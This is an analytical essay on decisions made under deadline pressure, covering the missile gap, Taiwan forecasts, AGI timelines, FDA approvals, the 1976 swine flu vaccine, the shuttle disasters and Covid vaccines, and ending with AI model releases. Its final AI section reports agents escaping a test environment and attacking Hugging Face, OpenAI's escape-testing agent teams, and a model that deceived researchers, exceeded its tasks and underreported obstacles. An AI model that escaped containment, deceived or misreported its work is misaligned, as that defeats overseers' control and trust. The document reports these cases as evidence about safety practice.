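The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. Many Americans concluded that their country would soon be unable to survive a Soviet attack. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles by 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 by 1961, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

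Official estimates of Soviet missiles fell as evidence came in. By early 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce if their leaders wanted as many missiles as possible, but people treated it as a forecast of what the leaders would do. The Soviet Union had decided to wait for better missiles rather than build its clumsy first one in large numbers. Kennedy accelerated American missile programmes in the spring of 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, long after the fear that helped start the build-up had collapsed.

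### China, Taiwan and 2027

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the Chinese threat to Taiwan would become manifest within six years. People turned this into a prediction of an invasion by 2027. In February 2023 William Burns, the director of the CIA, made the narrower claim that Xi Jinping had told the Chinese armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to do it.

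The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's forces said that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for taking control of the island. Forecasts of readiness and forecasts of an attack need to be scored separately, because China could be ready in 2027 and not attack, or attack before it is ready.

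The invasion forecast looks much weaker than it did in 2021. The readiness claim is still open and may stay hard to score, because nobody can observe readiness directly and Xi's purge of senior generals has added to the doubt. The Chinese leadership chose 2027, the army's centenary year, as a target for its own forces. Xi can move that date, and Taiwan will still be at risk after 2027 even if nothing has happened by then.

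### How far ahead the AI leaders are

AI companies and governments often say they must hurry because a rival is close behind. Researchers usually measure a lead as the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The studies used different measures, so open models may have caught up less than these figures suggest.

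Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and never less than four. Many of the best open models were Chinese by then. Another comparison found a lag of three months, which shows how much the answer depends on which models and years people include.

The gap between leading American companies is smaller, rarely more than a few months by Amodei's estimate. He knows the industry well but runs one of the companies. Such estimates are based mostly on released models, and an unreleased one can change the order. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that one training run, for Anthropic's Mythos model, put the frontier three months ahead of its previous trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the open models' lag is also three months.

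Knowing a company's lead in months doesn't tell us when a follower will catch up. If both advance at the same speed, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, adds that if AI begins to speed up its own development, the first company to benefit could get many years of progress ahead. Judging whether a three-month lead is trivial or decisive therefore requires a forecast about general AI, which is far less certain than the lead itself.

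### When general AI will arrive

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considered 2028 the single most likely year but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

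| Period | Chance that it arrives then | Chance if it has not arrived earlier | Closing rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 0.12 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 0.17 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Later | 24% | – | – |

On this forecast, the closing rate rises and then falls. If general AI has not arrived by 2033, that would suggest the problem is harder than Kokotajlo thought, so the risk of the window closing in any given year would then be lower.

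Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved in both directions. Forethought shows the average forecast on the website Metaculus falling from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Kokotajlo's median was once 2027 but moved later, while that of Ege Erdil, a well-known sceptic of early dates, moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* discusses a shift during 2025, when many experts pushed their dates back. Much of this shift reversed almost at once.

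By July 2026 Wiblin thought the year's evidence had brought his date forward by about a year, and that this was typical. AI agents had become useful sooner than he expected, companies' revenue had grown faster, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. But models were still bad at messy tasks such as running a café. He had also changed his mind about older evidence. In January he had argued that much of the progress in 2025 came from letting models think for longer, which could soon have made them too expensive. An analysis by Redwood Research then found that a successful answer still cost around 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks grew.

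Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something, so these changes don't show that they are careless. But if they could have predicted the direction of a revision, they should have made it already. An organisation that planned around the median date would have had to relax in late 2025 and hurry again a few months later.

The interview lists 14 mistakes that Ord thinks people make about these dates. One is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what will, as in the missile gap. Another is extending a trend without knowing where the finish line is. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the longest tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Wiblin reports that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has since doubled every four, and that the best models often manage tasks of 12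 to 24 hours. Extending the trend from 16 hours gives very different dates for different finish lines.

| Longest task that general AI would need to complete | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work (170 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 72 months |

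Even this table assumes that the trend will continue and that AI lacks only the ability to do long tasks. Ord doubts both assumptions. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending on chips at the recent rate, and whenever AI has mastered one set of tests, people have noticed another ability that it lacks. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work, where models can check whether they have succeeded.

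People also use the same words for different things. Kokotajlo's 2030 forecast is for AI that matches top experts. Ord's median is 2038, but for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and has doubled the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. The eight-year gap between them reflects both disagreement and a difference in what they are forecasting.

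Ord's best short summary of the date is "we don't know", but he warns that officials may take this as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to the mayor of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor should prepare an evacuation now and also start building defences against lava, even though these would take too long to help if the eruption comes within a year. A plan shouldn't depend on the window closing in one particular year.

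### Who gains from an early date

Hoga and Lehmann show that a forecaster can gain by exaggerating the chance of an early date, even if the scoring is fair. Suppose people receive their score as soon as the event happens, or at the end of ten years if it doesn't. Anyone who prefers rewards sooner will then care more about scoring well if the event comes early. By Hoga and Lehmann's formula, a forecaster who thinks the event is equally likely at any time in the ten years, and discounts later rewards by 10% a year, should report a 62% chance for the first five years instead of 50%.

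Hoga and Lehmann looked for this in the records of 202 forecasters on Metaculus, which awards points once the outcome is known. Some questions were about events with a fixed date, such as who would win an election. Others asked whether something would happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on deadline questions. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts on one type of question with the same person's forecasts on the other.

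That is good evidence that people expect sudden events too often, but weaker evidence of why. The gap could come from impatience for points, or from honestly overestimating change or overlooking how short the period is.

Outside tournaments, forecasters have more to gain from a particular answer. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the army and navy did. Davidson gave his warning while asking Congress for about $27 billion over six years. Heads of AI companies need investors, and Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. People who want more work on safety may also prefer an early date, because it gets attention.

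*AI 2027* shows how hard it is to identify a motive. When it came out in 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In a forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader called the choice of 2027 a bit disingenuous. One of the scenario's authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. The same author gave some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but said that catchiness was not an explicit consideration. Early dates can also hurt the forecasters, since critics will hold 2027 against them if the year passes uneventfully.

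Forecasters who have an interest in the outcome may still be right, so their interest is a reason to check the forecast rather than reject it. Compton, for example, wanted a faster bomb project, but he also had good reason to be afraid. A useful check is whether the forecaster gives probabilities for several dates and has kept a record of earlier forecasts.

No such record exists for most claims about closing windows, so we can't calculate how often they are wrong. The fears of a German bomb and a missile gap are famous partly because they were mistaken. The forecasts about Russia in 1914 and Iran since 1992 led people to act, and those actions changed the outcomes they were trying to predict. Counting only windows that have closed would bias the answer the other way, by leaving out those still open. Hoga and Lehmann avoided this by using only questions whose final date had passed, but a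 historian has no complete list of questions to start from.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a small set of forecasts in which biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently one took place. This is only weak evidence that they exaggerated the risk, because even if their estimates were exactly right, there would be about a 24% chance of seeing one attack or none, assuming attacks occur independently.

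## Release decisions for drugs, vaccines and spacecraft

Drug regulators leave better records than governments close to war. Each approved drug has a deadline, a decision date and a safety history that continues for years, so researchers can check whether decisions made close to the deadline turned out worse.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency had to review nine in ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997. Missing the target put tens of millions of dollars at risk, but once a drug was late, the agency had much less reason to hurry it.

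*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows how strongly deadlines affected the timing of drug approvals. After 1992, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Earlier drugs show no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12, then moved to month 10 when the deadline did.

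*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs were more likely to be withdrawn for safety, to receive a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and to have a dosage form that the manufacturer stopped selling.

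The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, few drugs would be left to compare them with, and those few might be unusual. FDA staff published their objections that July, and Carpenter's group replied that it stood by its conclusion. The 2012 paper then repeated the comparison on 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience.

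Two 2017 studies disagreed on whether drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had more safety problems afterwards. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), who were FDA officials, used the agency's internal database in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports that they could not predict boxed warnings or safety withdrawals from how close to the deadline a drug was approved. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, also counted official safety communications and found more safety events among near-deadline drugs.

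| Study | Drugs | Near-deadline drugs compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | New drugs after the 1992 law | Odds of withdrawal 5.5 times as high, boxed warning 4.4, discontinued dosage form 3.3 |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | Odds of withdrawal 6.9 times as high, boxed warning 3.3, discontinued dosage form 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010 | No association with withdrawals or boxed warnings |
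| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | 1.9 times the rate of all safety events |

An odds ratio of 6.9 would raise a withdrawal rate of 2% to about 12%. But withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs can change the ratio greatly. Schick's group had 11 withdrawals and may therefore have missed a real effect. Downing's group had three, so its result depends almost entirely on warnings, and one troubled drug can be counted several times. Near-deadline drugs probably did attract more warnings, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many more.

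The two sides disagree on how many drugs are near the deadline. Throckmorton said the vast majority are, but a BMJ summary of the Downing study gives the number as 52, fewer than a quarter. Some drugs go through several rounds of review, so the count may depend on which deadline a researcher assigns to them.

### Why bunching does not prove harm

A cluster of approvals just before a deadline shows that the deadline affects when officials sign, but not that they review less carefully. A reviewer who finishes in month five may wait until month six to sign.

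Drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been riskier to begin with. A drug with clear trial results can be approved early, while one with puzzling results takes all the time available and might have caused safety problems whenever the FDA approved it. Downing's group found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, which makes sense if the easy cases go fastest. Drugs approved after the deadline may look safer because the extra months went into fixing a problem.

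As a check, Carpenter and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with drugs that had reached the same point in their review before the deadlines existed, and it supported their result. They also looked at FDA advisory committee records and suggest that the harm comes late, when the agency settles a drug's label and decides how to warn doctors. If so, the FDA could prevent some of the harm without rejecting any more drugs.

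Another approach is to look at dates with no legal significance. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of American drug approvals came in December, about twice the average for other months. In a sample from Europe and Asia, the December share was 21%. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

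Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than others approved for the same disease in the same year. With these controls, the European result is statistically significant, but the American one narrowly misses the usual threshold. The December drugs were no more novel than the rest. Companies also don't seem to have timed risky applications for December, because drugs *due* for a decision that month had no more reports than others. The excess was larger in years when a greater share of approvals came in December.

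This is better evidence of hurry than bunching alone, though still indirect. Cohen and colleagues cannot see when regulators rejected drugs, and widely used drugs get more reports, although the pattern remained after adjusting for American usage. Their lowest estimate of the deaths is 1,400 a year. To get it, they take 77 December drugs, add 20% to a typical 1,200 reports each, and assume that 7.6% of the extra reports are deaths caused by hurry. They stress that they can't measure the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, so the net effect could be good.

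They propose that a regulator either hold back December approvals for a second look in January or cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. The cap would do little in the United States, where December approvals are typically already just under that limit.

The FDA recently tried much shorter deadlines through its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which promised decisions in one to two months. The FDA said in a fact sheet that safety standards would not change. PBS reported that staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill heard they could skip certain steps to meet senior officials' deadlines. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was too short for a thorough review, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. By November the agency had quietly shelved the programme, as Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to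 pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. In Downing's sample, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, so it will be some time before anyone knows whether drugs approved under the programme were less safe.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories found a swine flu virus in him and several other soldiers, and blood tests suggested that hundreds more had caught it. Many experts thought the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the government's response in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

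Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs, which took months. To have enough by autumn, they needed an order by about the end of March. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, presented this to his superiors as a "go or no go" decision. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

In March 1976, the US government had to decide only whether to order swine flu vaccine. Vaccinations could not begin until the doses were made, so it could have ordered them and waited until autumn to decide whether to use them. By then it would also have known whether the virus had spread during the southern hemisphere's winter. Officials instead committed themselves to more than they had to, which Neustadt and Fineberg list among the main faults of the affair.

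One of Sencer's advisers, Russell Alexander, raised the idea of a stockpile, but his colleagues did not pursue it. There was a serious argument against relying on one, because flu can cross a country in weeks and vaccinating 200 million people takes longer. In the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, most of the vaccine came too late. A stockpile might therefore have saved few lives if the virus had returned suddenly.

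How much that mattered depended on how likely an epidemic was. Experts later gave Neustadt and Fineberg estimates from about 2% to 20%, but nobody had asked them for a number in March. The plan also had no criteria for what evidence would stop it. The virus didn't spread anywhere else that summer, but the programme continued.

Injections began on 1 October, after Congress agreed to take on the manufacturers' legal liability. The epidemic never came, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

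Those cases don't show that ordering the vaccine was wrong, because the doses would have been worth far more than they cost if a 1918-like virus had returned. But only the order was urgent, and injecting people carried different risks from ordering the doses.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986 NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, after a night well below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between rocket segments. In a teleconference that evening, they recommended not launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. On that flight, more hot gas had leaked past the seals than on any other.

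Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75 °F. He was right, and the seven flights with damaged O-rings showed no obvious link between damage and temperature. But the engineers' charts left out the flights without damage. Across all 23 flights, O-rings were damaged on all four launches below 65 °F and on three of the 19 warmer ones. Researchers make a similar mistake when they exclude people who run out of time from an experiment.

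Mulloy also complained that the eve of a launch was no time to invent a new launch rule, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

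Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had been asked to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally, he said, a contractor had to show that a launch was safe. The engineers could not prove that this one would fail, because no shuttle had flown in such cold.

Under Bernanke's rule, it was enough to justify delaying the Challenger launch that the danger a delay would remove outweighed the harm it would do. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure, which they put at at least 13% at 31 °F and about 2% at 60 °F. This comparison extrapolates well beyond the data, but even if the true difference was one percentage point, a warmer day was worth waiting for unless the delay would do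 more harm than a 1% chance of losing the shuttle and its crew.

Another delay would have made it harder for NASA to keep to its schedule. NASA planned 15 flights that year, and two of them carried probes that had to leave for Jupiter in May. But Challenger's own mission had no such launch window, and NASA had already postponed it several times.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan shows that engineers and managers had seen damaged O-rings since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided it was acceptable and flew again, so each successful flight made the next damaged seal look more normal. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the people in the teleconference followed NASA's rules, which required hard numbers that the engineers did not have. She disagrees with the usual story that managers knowingly gambled to keep to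 a schedule.

Vaughan accepts that there was schedule pressure. She thinks it had shaped what people at NASA considered normal long before that evening, so no one had to order them to take a risk. Her account explains the years of accepted damage better than pressure on the night does, but it is weaker on why Thiokol changed its mind within half an hour, with no new data, after its customer complained.

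### Columbia and the date for Node 2

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had made a hole in the wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Foam had been coming off shuttles since the early flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators, who consulted Vaughan, saw the same pattern as in the 1986 Challenger accident.

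They also found that NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a module that would complete the core of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002 a large piece of foam had come off another shuttle and hit a booster. NASA assigned engineers to study the foam loss, but did not classify it as a problem that had to be solved before the next flight. It then let the due date for their study slip until after Columbia's launch.

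While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers turned them down. The investigators noted that these engineers, like Thiokol's, had to prove there was a danger. The managers had reason to dislike a finding that foam threatened Columbia, because it would also delay the flights before Node 2.

The investigators described this pressure as subtle, and nobody can say whether pictures would have saved the crew. But NASA could postpone the Node 2 launch. It launched the module in October 2007, more than three and a half years late, and the station survived the delay.

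### Keeping safety away from the schedule

The investigators told NASA to set up an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the technical requirements and would approve or reject every exception to them. Headquarters would fund the group directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A project manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would then need permission from someone who gained nothing from launching on time.

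NASA created the authority but soon reorganised it so that engineers answered to the directors of its regional centres. A serious test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off one part of its tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely. Griffin had argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would cause a worse rush before the shuttle's retirement in 2010.

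The new system changed how officials discussed the risk more than it changed what they decided. In 1986 the most senior launch officials never heard about Thiokol's objections, whereas in 2006 Griffin knew exactly who opposed the launch and why when he accepted the risk. He also gave reasons that others could check. Unlike Columbia's crew, the 2006 crew could shelter on the space station, so losing the shuttle would not necessarily have meant losing the crew.

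All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely, but that is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 without a loss. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting each shuttle in orbit, so the record doesn't show how much the authority contributed.

### A hurried flight to the Moon

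NASA also planned Apollo 8 under time pressure. In August 1968 the lunar lander was behind schedule, and George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending a crew around the Moon in December without it. No crew had yet flown in an Apollo spacecraft or on the Saturn V rocket, which had shaken badly on its latest test, in April, when two of its engines shut down. American intelligence also suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon.

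The flight succeeded, and Apollo 11 landed the following July. But, as with the satellite team's launch, one success is weak evidence about whether the risk was wise. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 carried no lander, so the same explosion would have killed its crew.

The decision was better than its speed suggests. NASA had found the causes of the April failures and tested the repairs on the ground. It also decided in stages, beginning preparations in August but committing only in November, after a crew had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit on Apollo 7. NASA would also learn about navigation and communication near the Moon from the flight while it waited for the lander, which was already late.

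The deadline set by Soviet competition was less firm than it seemed. An unmanned Soviet spacecraft had carried tortoises around the Moon in September, but another lost its air and crashed in November, and no cosmonaut ever made the trip. Low's plan made sense even without a rival, because NASA also wanted to land before 1970, but some other arguments for speed depended on the competition.

### The Covid vaccines and a rule set in advance

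In 2020 President Trump repeatedly suggested that a Covid vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. On 6 October the FDA published guidance on the evidence it would require for emergency use. It required trials to have followed at least half their participants for two months after their last dose, because most side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House had held up the guidance, and Trump called it a "political hit job". In practice, the guidance ruled out authorisation before the election.

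Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked. It had enough safety data to apply for authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Counting from the first result, the rule delayed the application by at most 11 days. That was still a serious delay, because Covid was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. But doses were scarce at first, and a vaccine that seemed rushed for an election might have put off many of the people who needed it.

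The rule was hard to relax partly because the FDA had published it before anyone knew the results. If officials had chosen the two-month period after seeing the results, every extra week would have looked like a judgement on that company's vaccine. But setting a rule in advance works only if somebody has foreseen the danger. NASA's launch rules had no temperature limit for the O-rings, so the engineers had to propose one at the Challenger teleconference the night before the launch.

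The government had also avoided the mistake of 1976. Companies made millions of doses while the trials were still running, and the government took on much of the financial risk. The two months of follow-up delayed the injections but not the manufacturing. If the trials had gone badly, the government could have thrown the doses away.

About 20,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's main trial. A side effect as rare as Guillain-Barré was in 1976, at one case in 100,000, would probably not have appeared no matter how far beyond two months the FDA had extended the follow-up. Doctors noticed heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Protecting people from dangers that rare depends on close monitoring after release and a willingness to stop, as the government did within 11 weeks in 1976.

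## Release decisions for AI models

How far a company can undo a release depends on what it releases. The leading American companies run most of their models on their own servers, which customers reach over the internet. These companies can later block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw a model. A company can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them, and skilled users can remove the safeguards.

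Offering a model through a server is only partly reversible. If someone has used the model to steal a hospital's records, withdrawing it won't undo the theft. Competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, and keep what they gain. A launch may also lead a rival to launch sooner, and the rival may not slow down if the first company withdraws its model.

### From months of testing to days

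OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. Windows Central repeated an unnamed source's complaint that OpenAI had planned the launch party "before knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Even then, the company didn't ship everything on launch day. It demonstrated a new voice mode in May, held it back for more safety work, and gave it to a small group in July and to most paying users in the autumn. It could therefore keep its announcement date and still delay the product.

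In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

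Both accounts could be true. Software can quickly repeat an existing check, but people may need weeks to find a danger that nobody has thought of. One source told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a report on a model's safety tests and limitations. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for major releases. Google said it had tested the model and would publish a card, which it did in mid-April. Until then, outsiders could not check Google's claim about testing, though the missing card did not prove that the company had skipped the tests.

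In July 2026, some outside testers still had days instead of weeks to test models before launch, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests in that time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames the voluntary nature of access, because testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. Testers have an interest in asking for more access, and nobody has published a record of testing times that would show how typical these complaints are.

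### Launch dates that moved in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. The company wanted them to repair their own systems before similar models became common.

In an accident in July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). In early August, OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* says this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

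On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the critical rating on 1 September and began releasing it within days. A model gets that rating if, for example, it can break into many well-defended systems through unknown flaws without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's rules then call for halting further development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. The rating therefore doesn't rule out a release if OpenAI judges its safeguards strong enough.

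Later that month, a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and now trains its most advanced models offline, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The pause had option value because it let OpenAI find the flaws while it could still fix them.

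OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

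OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, we can't tell from it whether GPT-6.2 improved on the model OpenAI shelved.

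Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and he promised to extend the delay if the safety work had not progressed far enough by January, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

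### What the delays cost

Neither company has said how much money it lost.

| Decision | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks | No figure |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | 11 days | A "competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra | No figure |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | More than 100 staff moving to safety work; no revenue figure |

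OpenAI says it accepted the drawbacks of its pause without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Some precautions also require resources for as long as they are in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power.

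The seven-week wait for a new Astra does not seem to have done OpenAI lasting damage. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had put off its stock market listing until 2027, but Bloomberg does not connect this with the shelved model. Outsiders can't see which customers left during the wait, but the release was evidently still very valuable despite the delay.

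Anthropic has more reason to worry about being late. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The full effect of the delay will become clear only when its next model has to compete.

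Both companies also gain from looking willing to make sacrifices. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Without figures, outsiders can't judge how large those sacrifices were.

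### When caution depends on competitors

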